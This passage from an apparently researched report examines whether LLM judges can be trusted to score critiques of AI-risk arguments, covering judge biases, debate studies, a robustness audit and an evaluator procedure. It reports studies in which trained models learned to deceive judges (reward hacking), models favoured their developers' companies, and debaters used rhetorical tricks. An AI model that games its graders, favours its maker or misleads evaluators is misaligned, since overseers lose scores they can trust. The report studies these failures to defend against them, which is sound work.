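Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, using a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the standard of quality. They trained smaller judges to imitate its scores, then trained other models to write answers that the smaller judges would score highly. When the smaller judges scored answers without reasoning first, their scores kept rising, while the large model's scores for the same answers began to fall.

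When the smaller judges reasoned before scoring, the large model's scores rose too, but the researchers read the answers and found that the models had learned to deceive judges instead of writing well. The deception also worked on GPT-4.1, which had played no part in the training. In GPT-4.1's judgments, a small 2024 model beat Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90% of creative-writing comparisons and ranked above several much stronger models. The researchers had added instructions to the judges' prompts to prevent this kind of cheating.

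Before anyone trained a model against them, the two kinds of judges agreed with the large model almost equally well. High agreement on a fixed set of texts therefore does not show how reliable a judge will be once a model has been trained against it.

Gaming is a concern for the judge trained on LMCA, which gives a single digit without reasoning. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* calls training models against such judges a natural next step and predicts that reward hacking will be a major challenge. Cooper and colleagues already use models to score newly written critiques. They show the scoring model the existing critiques of the same position with their expert ratings, and report that its scores are fairly accurate. They hope to expand the Conceptual Reasoning Index to include a measure of how well models argue. If developers then trained their models to do well on that measure, the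 scoring model's scores could become less accurate.

### What carries over to AI risk

The math and image studies show that judges can be too ready to accept a coherent text. Arguments about AI risk leave a lot of room for this error, because a judge can check a calculation or a chart but cannot look up whether AI systems will seek power. Judges in the image study could be persuaded even on easy questions that they could answer themselves, where the share of wrong answers they rejected fell from 84% to 77%.

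The effect sizes from the image study do not apply to critiques of arguments about AI risk. In that study, the explanation was added to the answer, and a judge could ignore it and look at the image. In a critique, the explanation is what the judge has to evaluate, so the score should depend on the reasons given, but it is hard to tell a good reason from one that only sounds good.

*Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) used arguments that earlier researchers had classed as strong or weak, and the models did not reliably tell them apart. But some of the models' apparent mistakes may have been reasonable disagreements with the researchers' classifications.

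Researchers can change something that should make no difference to an argument's score, such as the author's name, and see whether the score changes. They can do this without an answer key, which they would need to measure how many weak arguments about AI risk a judge accepts.

### Where the LMCA rubric resists gaming

Several rules in the LMCA rubric work against the tricks in these studies, especially those that give no strength for appeals to authority or confident wording. The dead-weight score also discourages padding. But these rules help only if the judge follows them. Hwang and colleagues also told their judges to score the math, and many still gave extra credit for claims of expert approval.

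The main way to game the rubric is to add bad arguments to a good one. This generally does not reduce strength × centrality, even if, as Cooper and colleagues write, the bad arguments make up 90% of the critique. Not penalizing them makes sense if the judge is a careful expert, because a mistake elsewhere does not weaken a good objection. But a judge that sometimes accepts bad arguments gives critics a reason to include more of them. If it wrongly accepts each one 5% of the time, independently, a critique with ten bad arguments has a 40% chance of getting undeserved credit for at least one.

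The correctness score should reveal this, since it would fall from 1 to 0.1 if nine wrong arguments were added to one right argument of equal importance. Evaluators should therefore always read the product alongside the correctness score. But raters need to verify factual claims only where that is easy, and can otherwise use their own uninformed estimate. They also leave out any part that is too unclear to assess. A false statistic from an obscure report could therefore still get partial credit, and a vague claim could have no effect on the correctness score, though it should lower the clarity score. The dead-weight score would not help, since a long critique full of mistakes could contain no dead weight.

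Flooding is more effective when software combines the scores of many arguments. Under the QuAD rule, a claim with a base score of 0.5 and a single attacker that scores 0.6 gets a final score of 0.2. If its supporters then submit 20 nearly worthless arguments that score 0.1 each, the supporting value becomes 1 − 0.5 × 0.9²⁰, or about 0.94, and the claim's final score rises to about 0.57. AI makes it easy to write 20 such arguments. An evaluator can limit the damage by merging duplicates or by comparing only each side's best few arguments, although someone then has to decide which ones are best.

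### Judges with opinions about AI

An LLM judge may also lean toward one side of the disputed claim. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports estimates of this risk from 241 models. More expensive models, which are usually more capable, gave higher estimates, so an evaluator who switches to a better judge may also get one that rates the risk higher. Newer models gave more similar estimates, which makes it harder to detect a shared leaning by comparing them.

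A judge's opinion can affect its scores directly, because raters using the LMCA rubric are supposed to rely on their own confidence when a statement is uncertain. A judge that puts the risk at 10% would give a low correctness score to the statement that AI will probably cause an existential catastrophe, and a high one to the statement that it probably won't. Strength scores should depend less on the judge's opinion, but nobody seems to have published a test of this in which LLM judges score matched arguments for and against AI risk.

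The nearest evidence comes from other tasks. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus, 2026) asked 11 models to estimate salaries. Changing only the job title to one related to AI raised the estimates by about 10%, although the real difference between the matched jobs was under 3%. A model that overrates AI's value might favor optimistic arguments. But it might also more readily believe that AI will become powerful enough to be dangerous, so the direction of any bias in risk debates is hard to predict.

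Judges might also favor the companies that made them. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) had 21 models discuss 206 negative news stories about AI companies. They scored favoritism from 0 (none) to 1 (completely favorable to the model's own company and completely unfavorable to the others).

| Developer of the models | Favoritism toward own company |
|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 |
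| Anthropic | 0.047 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 |
| Alibaba, Meta, Google | No clear effect |

At each of the four companies whose models showed clear favoritism, the newest model showed the least. This may be real progress, or newer models may be better at noticing that they are being tested. When models graded other models' answers without knowing who had written them, they did not favor those from their own company. But an argument about AI risk may name the judge's developer, for instance by citing the hacking incidents at Anthropic and OpenAI. A judge from one of these companies could be too lenient toward a critique that downplays the incidents.

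Judges may also favor their own writing. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every judge ranked its own answers higher than outside judges did. Revealing who had written the answers reduced this bias by about 8%, although the researchers had expected it to increase. A judge can apparently favor its own way of writing without being told that the text is its own.

*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) instead found no detectable preference for a model's own text, only a general preference for text written by models. The two findings may differ because the researchers used different tasks or measured bias differently. Either bias would unfairly favor an AI-written brief over a human-written one.

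### A robustness audit

An evaluator can check a judge for these problems without knowing whether the disputed claim is true. A reasonable sample is 20 arguments from each side. The judge should score each argument five times to show how much its scores vary by chance. It should also score four altered versions of each argument five times each, for a total of 1,000 scores per judge.

| Test | What the evaluator does | Result that should lower trust |
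|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Rewords the argument and checks that its meaning is the same | Scores change by clearly more than they do between runs |
| Pad | Adds material that gives no further reason | Scores rise |
| Hide the source | Removes the author's name, then tries different names | Scores depend on the name |
| Mirror the stance | Applies the same reasoning to the opposite conclusion | One side consistently scores higher |
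| Compare unrelated judges | Repeats the scoring with models from other developers | The judges rank the arguments differently |

How much a score change matters depends on the gap between the scores being compared. If two briefs score 0.62 and 0.55, and padding raises scores by 0.08, padding alone could explain the difference, so it doesn't show which brief is better argued. The same judge could still separate a critique that scores 0.9 from one that scores 0.1. The average change across many arguments is more informative than the change in a single argument's score, which may be due to chance.

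The padding test needs two versions, because judges in the image study resisted empty filler but accepted plausible explanations. One version can add generic sentences, and the other can fluently restate a point the argument has already made. A third check is to add an argument that the evaluator knows is wrong. Under the LMCA rubric, correctness should then fall while strength × centrality should stay the same.

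*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that labeling a text as the judge's own or as someone else's can bias the judge's score in either direction, so hiding the source is worthwhile. But the medical study suggests that hiding names will not remove a preference for a familiar style. So the evaluator can also have a model unrelated to the judge rewrite both sides in the same style, then check that the rewriting has not improved either argument.

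The mirrored pairs are the hardest to write, and the safest are those for which the rubric already gives the answer. "Most experts think the risk is high" and "most experts think the risk is low" should both get zero for strength if neither gives another reason. Another pair could be "power is useful to most AI agents, so they will seek it" and "obedience is useful to most AI agents, so they will obey." Both make the same questionable step from "useful" to "will pursue". A judge that penalizes this gap in only one of them is probably influenced by the conclusion. Scores for correctness may differ more, since the premises may not be equally plausible.

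Having a model write a new argument for each side is a poor way to test whether a judge favors one side. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment* (2025), an LLM judge rated models' arguments as clearer, more relevant and better supported when they contradicted the models' earlier beliefs. A gap between the two sides' scores could therefore come from the model that wrote the arguments rather than from the judge.

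Disagreement between unrelated judges is a good reason to distrust a score, but agreement is weaker evidence in its favor. The judges may share a bias toward model-written text or toward one view of AI risk, and a text that deceives one may deceive the others. The evaluator should read some of the highest-scoring arguments, as Liu, Yu and colleagues did when they discovered the deception. Keeping one judge secret from the writers also helps. If a text scores much higher with a judge the writer could consult than with the secret one, the writer may have revised the text to suit the known judge.

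A judge could pass most of these tests by giving every argument the same score. The audit therefore also needs edits that should lower the score, such as removing the only reason a critique gives or replacing a sound objection with one that misreads the position. If the score barely falls, the judge is not evaluating the argument.

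## Using scores to help a human evaluator

An automated judge can pass a robustness audit and still not help the people who read its scores, because they may ignore the accurate scores or follow the inaccurate ones. In practice, it matters whether people evaluate arguments better with the tool than without it, but nobody seems to have published a direct test of this on arguments about AI risk.

The closest evidence comes from LMCA, where Emery Cooper's ratings moved closer to the expert group's final average after she rechecked them with access to the best models' judgments. But Cooper and colleagues report that most of the benefit seemed to come from the rechecking rather than the model judgments.

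This is weak evidence because it is one person's impression. Cooper did not recheck a comparison set of critiques without the models, so nobody can separate the two effects. She was also an unusual user, since she had rated hundreds of critiques and the models of the time agreed with her less closely than other experts did. A policy analyst new to the subject might learn more from a model's judgment or be more easily misled by it.

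### Debates between AI models

Researchers have tested AI help more thoroughly on questions with known answers. In one method, called debate, two AI models argue for opposite answers and a person decides which is right. Researchers often compare it with consultancy, where one AI adviser argues for an answer that is wrong about half the time.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested both methods on claims about COVID-19. They recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about the disease and half with skeptical ones. Participants judged whether a claim was true, questioned one or two copies of GPT-4o over three rounds, and then judged the claim again.

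| Participants | Type of help | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | Debate | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| Mainstream | Single adviser | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Skeptical | Debate | 62.0% | 69.0% |
| Skeptical | Single adviser | 59.3% | 64.3% |

The abstract reports that debate improved accuracy by 15.2% for mainstream participants and 4.7% for skeptics, but these figures are the percentage-point gaps in final accuracy between debate and the single adviser. Debate itself improved accuracy by about 7 points in both groups. The gap was larger for mainstream participants because the single adviser made them less accurate. The gap for skeptics could be due to chance.

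Mainstream participants lost the most accuracy when they started with the right answer and the adviser argued against it. Only 39.5% of their answers were still right afterward. An evaluator who sees one LLM judge's verdict is in a similar position, though a useful judge should be wrong less than half the time. The study had no group that reconsidered the claim without AI, so some of the 7 points may have come from reconsidering alone.

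*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used ten scientific and technological topics that few people know much about, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). The human experiments had 507 participants in total. In the main debate condition, people chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single adviser, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change small enough to be due to chance.

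People who guess between two answers are right half the time on average, so some of the rise from 41.3% to 57.6% could have come from guessers changing their guesses. That would not explain the part of the rise above 50%, but 57.6% is still a modest result for people who have just read the case for the right answer.

Without reading the debates, AI models did better than people on the same questions. Claude Sonnet 4 got 85% right before reading the debates and 79% after, a fall that could be due to chance. GPT-5.2's score rose from 85% to 90%. Carro and colleagues think the models probably knew many of the facts from their training. In the COVID-19 study, GPT-4o judged the debates about as accurately as people did. Debate helped people, but neither study shows that a person with AI help does better than an AI alone.

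### How debaters can mislead the evaluator

Debate should favor the truth if false claims are harder to defend than true ones. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether rhetorical tricks weaken this advantage. The researchers had AI models debate who was guilty in four detective stories with known solutions. In some versions one side used a trick, and that side was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. The researchers planned for 400 participants and analyzed the answers of 369, each of whom judged one debate.

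| Trick | Shift toward the side that used it | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring (making early information dominate) | 9.2 points | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Fallacies | 7.1 points | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| Jargon | 7.2 points | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Verbosity | 11.1 points | −0.8 to 22.3 |
| All four combined | 8.6 points | 2.9 to 14.2 |

Only the combined effect of the tricks was statistically significant, and the experiment was too small to show which trick works best. The result for verbosity is also hard to interpret because the longer version contained an extra supporting reason, which people may sensibly have given some weight. The combined effect may be larger than the usual effect of such tricks, because the researchers kept only debates in which the trick had swayed at least one of six AI models.

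People who correctly identified the side using a trick chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Noticing the trick may have protected them. But people answered the question about bias only after they had decided, and someone who has just rejected a side may be quicker to call it biased.

Speaking order may matter too. People were right 63% of the time when the side with the truth spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. The order was fixed within each of the four stories, so some of the difference could come from the stories. An evaluator reading opposing briefs on AI risk can still vary which side they read first.

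### Why known answers are an imperfect test

Researchers use questions with known answers so that they can count how often people are right. The COVID-19 claims came with verdicts that experts had checked against journal articles, and each detective story's writer had decided who was guilty. If a debate raises someone's estimate that AI systems will seek power from 30% to 60%, nobody can mark the change as right or wrong.

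Debate may also look more useful on questions with known answers than it would be on AI risk. A debater who defends a true claim about masks can cite a study, and the opponent has to explain it away. In a dispute over whether agents will pursue power just because it is useful, each side may have only an analogy to offer.

The experiments also asked people to choose between two conclusions. Someone who scores critiques has to judge how much each one weakens the argument it criticizes, and may need to give a high score to a critique whose conclusion is false. People who get better at choosing conclusions may therefore not get better at scoring critiques.

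A more relevant experiment would have people rate critiques of AI risk arguments, with a randomly chosen group seeing a model's scores, and compare their ratings with those of people who worked without the scores. The critiques could include planted mistakes that people on both sides of the debate would agree are mistakes, such as a misread premise. The experiment would show whether the scores help people find bad arguments, though not who is right about AI risk.

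### What to show the evaluator

A tool can show a number, a ranking, a list of flaws, a premise map or a set of questions. The best comparison of displays comes from fact-checking. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) asked people to check sentences written by Google's Gemini models. An AI assistant searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict with a confidence level. Different groups saw different parts of this output, and the analysis covered the 280 sentences on which the AI was least confident.

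| What people saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and selected quotations | Higher | No clear change |
| Verdict alone | Higher | No clear change |
| Verdict and confidence | Higher | Lower |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | Higher | Lower |
| Two opposing cases | No clear change | No clear change |

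Quotations raised people's accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI's verdict was right, and did no apparent harm when it was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% when the verdict was right, but people also accepted more of the AI's mistakes, which researchers call over-reliance. Only the quotations clearly improved accuracy overall, from 69.3% to 73.3%.

These effects changed as people gained experience. In a later round, the same pool of people had become better at checking facts, and the quotations no longer helped. Showing them everything, including the verdict and confidence, made them less accurate than when they worked alone. An evaluator who benefits from a tool at first should therefore check later whether it still helps.

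A single score is quick to read, but its meaning depends on which model assigned it. According to *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), two models that correlated equally well with human essay scores differed by up to 219 points out of 1,000 on the same essays. Upgrading to a newer version of the same model shifted scores by up to 13% of the scale. A 219-point difference is equivalent to about 0.22 on LMCA's scale, enough to separate a mediocre critique from a good one.

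A ranking avoids that problem and is useful for deciding what to read first. But it can't show that every critique on the list is bad, and it makes a difference of 0.01 look as important as a difference of 0.5. Grouping critiques with similar scores would reduce the second problem, though nobody seems to have tested whether evaluators judge better with groups.

A list of flaws gives the evaluator something to check, but it may leave out the most serious ones. *Guiding LLM Peer Reviewers* (Preiss and Yang, 2026) compared AI reviews of 98 pieces of health research with reviews by human specialists. The AI reviews covered the specialists' points about strengths more reliably than their points about weaknesses. The study also gave the model the specialists' score before it wrote its review. When this corrected a wrong score, the model's reasons changed too. An evaluator should therefore ask for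 the flaws before the score, or the model may produce reasons that justify a score it has already given.

Fact-checkers could compare the AI's quotations with the sentence they were checking. A list of flaws can allow a similar comparison by quoting the passage that each flaw concerns. If one listed flaw is that a critic misreads Carlsmith's fourth step, the model should quote both the step and the critic's version of it. The evaluator can then compare them without having to trust the model's explanation.

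A premise map lets people judge an argument one step at a time. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) ran the nearest test of this in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*. They had GPT-5-mini split difficult questions into smaller ones. People answered the parts that the model was unsure about, and the model combined the answers. Accuracy rose by 25 points on questions about long texts and by 10 points on factual questions that required web searches, though each figure is based on about 30 questions at most. Accuracy did not improve on detecting deception. Xu and colleagues suspect that the smaller questions covered the topic of a conversation instead of whether the AI in it was being deceptive. A premise map could fail similarly if it covered every claim in an article on AI risk but left out the inference that critics reject.

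Questions avoid giving the evaluator a verdict at all. In a position paper, Musi, Kokciyan and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Reasonable Parrots*, propose a chatbot with four characters:

- The Socratic parrot questions the user's starting points.
- The Cynical parrot attacks claims and arguments.
- The Eclectic parrot suggests other ways of looking at the issue.
- The Aristotelian parrot points out fallacies and weak reasoning.

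For the shutdown argument, the Socratic parrot might ask why a capable system would do whatever helps it finish its task. The Eclectic parrot might ask whether the system could also have the goal of following instructions. The paper's only evidence is a few sample conversations about a child who wants a new phone, so nobody knows whether the parrots improve people's judgment. Questions can also be one-sided. A chatbot that asked for proof only for arguments that AI is dangerous would push people toward the opposite view without giving a score.

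### When to show it

The evidence on timing favors having evaluators form their own judgment first, provided they have enough time. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) gave 393 people a set of documents that varied in relevance, trustworthiness and point of view. Participants had to make a decision about a civic issue and defend it in an essay, a task similar to a policy analyst's work. They had either 10 or 30 minutes, and could use a chatbot for the first third of the time, the last third, all of it or none of it.

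People given 30 minutes wrote better essays and remembered the documents better if they began alone than if they had the chatbot from the start. People given 10 minutes wrote better essays if they had the chatbot from the start. The group that began alone included people who never got the chatbot, so the 30-minute result supports starting alone but doesn't show that adding AI later helps. The chatbot also gave general assistance, not scores.

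People's ratings of their own critical thinking barely differed between the groups, though their performance did. This is another reason not to rely on an evaluator's impression, including Cooper's, of how much a tool helped.

Showing AI answers to people who haven't decided yet can help mainly by giving them an answer to copy. In another of Xu and colleagues' tests, people saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, on the questions where the model was least confident. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's own 37.7%. It rose by 17.4 points where the model was right and by 5.3 points where the model was wrong, though the smaller rise could be due to chance. There was little sign that people had become better at catching the model's mistakes.

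The model should not see the evaluator's score first either. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) tested how earlier scores affect LLM judges by adding a random score below 4 out of 5 to some prompts and presenting it as a real evaluation. The paper concluded that earlier scores compromise a judge's independence. A model that sees the evaluator's 0.3 may therefore return something close to 0.3, and the evaluator could mistake this for independent support.

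### Disagreement as a reason to look again

If the evaluator and the model score separately, the evaluator can spend more time where their scores differ. Cooper did this for the rest of LMCA, checking her largest disagreements with the strongest models. This method finds oversights efficiently, but it misses mistakes that the person and the model share. If the person sometimes wrongly changes a score to match the model's, it also makes the model look more accurate than it is.

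A disagreement may also mean that the rubric is unclear. *Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal* (van der Kuil, Messina Coimbra and colleagues, 2026) compared five AI models with human experts at checking how well scientific studies had reported their methods. One checklist question asked whether a study gave group sizes for every statistical model its authors had tried. The AI models often answered yes after finding sizes for only some of the statistical models. The researchers split the question into one about the final statistical model and one about all of them.

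They clarified or removed other questions that had caused disagreement. On the original set of studies, GPT-5 mini's kappa with the human experts rose from 0.52 to 0.73, and the other four models improved too. Some of this improvement probably came from dropping hard questions. Better agreement on individual questions didn't always improve the ranking of studies. The correlation between GPT-5 mini's ranking of the same studies and the experts' ranking fell from 0.63 to 0.41.

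This method could help with the LMCA rubric. If a model's scores and an evaluator's repeatedly differ over whether an objection is already "priced in", a clearer rule may help more than rereading the critiques. But a clearer rule does not settle a disagreement about the world. If the evaluator thinks developers can control advanced AI and the model's scores reflect doubt about that, both may apply the same rule correctly and still give different scores.

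The model's confidence is another possible signal, but it works only if the model is less confident when it is wrong. Jain and colleagues' fact-checking AI met this condition, and sending only its least confident cases to people raised overall accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%, or to 91.3% when those people also saw the quotations. Xu and colleagues' model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right, and combining it with people raised accuracy only from 68.9% to 69.3%. Researchers can check a model's confidence on facts by counting its mistakes, but on contested claims about AI risk they can only compare it with expert ratings. Disagreement is therefore the more practical signal for these claims.

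### A procedure for a dozen arguments

Suppose an evaluator wants to judge 12 critiques about the claim that capable AI agents will seek power over people. Six attack a brief that defends the claim, and six attack a brief that rejects it. Nobody has tested the steps below on arguments about AI risk, so "tested" here means that researchers have tested the step, or something close to it, on another task.

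1. Shuffle the critiques so that the two sides are mixed. (Merely reasonable. Speaking order may have affected the detective debates, but the researchers did not test shuffling as a remedy.)
2. Read each critique without AI help. Write down a score from 0 to 1, a one-sentence reason and a confidence level. (Tested. Starting alone led to better essays when people had enough time.)
3. Have the model score the critiques without seeing the evaluator's scores, and ask for strength, centrality and correctness in separate requests. (Tested. Earlier scores can influence a judge. In an exploratory test on essays, separate requests halved the tendency for one overall impression to affect every score.)
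4. Adjust for how harsh or generous the model is overall. (Tested on essays, where 30 to 100 human-scored examples corrected most of the error that could be corrected. With only 12 critiques, the adjustment is rough.)
5. Reread the critiques with the largest remaining gaps, and two others chosen at random. (Merely reasonable. Cooper's ratings improved after she rechecked them, but she had no comparison group. The random choices give the evaluator a chance of catching mistakes that the model shares.)
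6. Look at the passages the model quotes before reading its explanation. (Tested in part. Quotations helped fact-checkers without causing over-reliance, but nobody tested showing the explanation afterward.)
7. Change a score only for a reason that can be written down, and keep the original score. (Merely reasonable. LMCA's experts followed a similar rule in their discussions.)

In this example, the evaluator's scores average 0.35 and the model's average 0.50. The evaluator therefore subtracts 0.15 from each of the model's scores before comparing them. Four of the 12 critiques might look like this:

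| Critique | Evaluator | Model | Model, adjusted | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents need not pursue something just because it is useful | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Developers could train systems to accept shutdown | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.45 | +0.05 |
| Most experts are not worried | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.35 | +0.35 |
| The brief's definition of "misaligned" covers harmless systems | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.20 | −0.40 |

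The last two critiques deserve another look. Before the adjustment, the gap for the critique of the definition was 0.25, only slightly more than the 0.20 for the critique about shutdown. A gap of 0.3 is a sensible threshold for rereading, since discussion reduced nearly all of the LMCA experts' large disagreements to 0.3 or less.

On rereading, the evaluator keeps the zero for "most experts are not worried", because its only reason is an appeal to authority. For the critique of the definition, the model quoted a footnote in the brief that limits "misaligned" to systems that would cause serious harm. The evaluator, who had missed the footnote, checks it and lowers the score to 0.2. Averaging the two sets of scores would have made both results worse, because the model was wrong about one critique and right about the other.

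The evaluator should also compare the average gap between the model's adjusted scores and their own for the six critiques of each brief. If the model's scores are 0.1 higher than the evaluator's for critiques of the worried brief and 0.1 lower for critiques of the skeptical one, the model or the evaluator may be leaning toward one side. The evaluator can't tell which from the gap alone, but can test the model with mirrored arguments from the robustness audit. A second evaluator with the opposite view can help test the first.

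If several people take part, they should score separately and combine their scores before discussing them. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, groups were most accurate when the researchers weighted each person's vote by their confidence. Accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debates to 65.3% after. Group discussion after a debate left accuracy almost unchanged. The questions in these experiments had right answers, so anyone using this method on AI risk should report the separate scores as well as the combined one.

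The first reading of 12 short critiques would take one to three hours at the pace of LMCA's raters. Someone with only a few minutes may do better to start with the AI, as people did in the 10-minute version of the essay experiment, but should treat the result as provisional.

An evaluator who keeps their original scores and reasons can test whether the tool helps. After a few dozen critiques, an outside expert can compare the original and revised assessments without being told which is which. The evaluator should also recheck some critiques, chosen at random, without seeing the model's scores, to separate the effect of those scores from the benefit of rereading.
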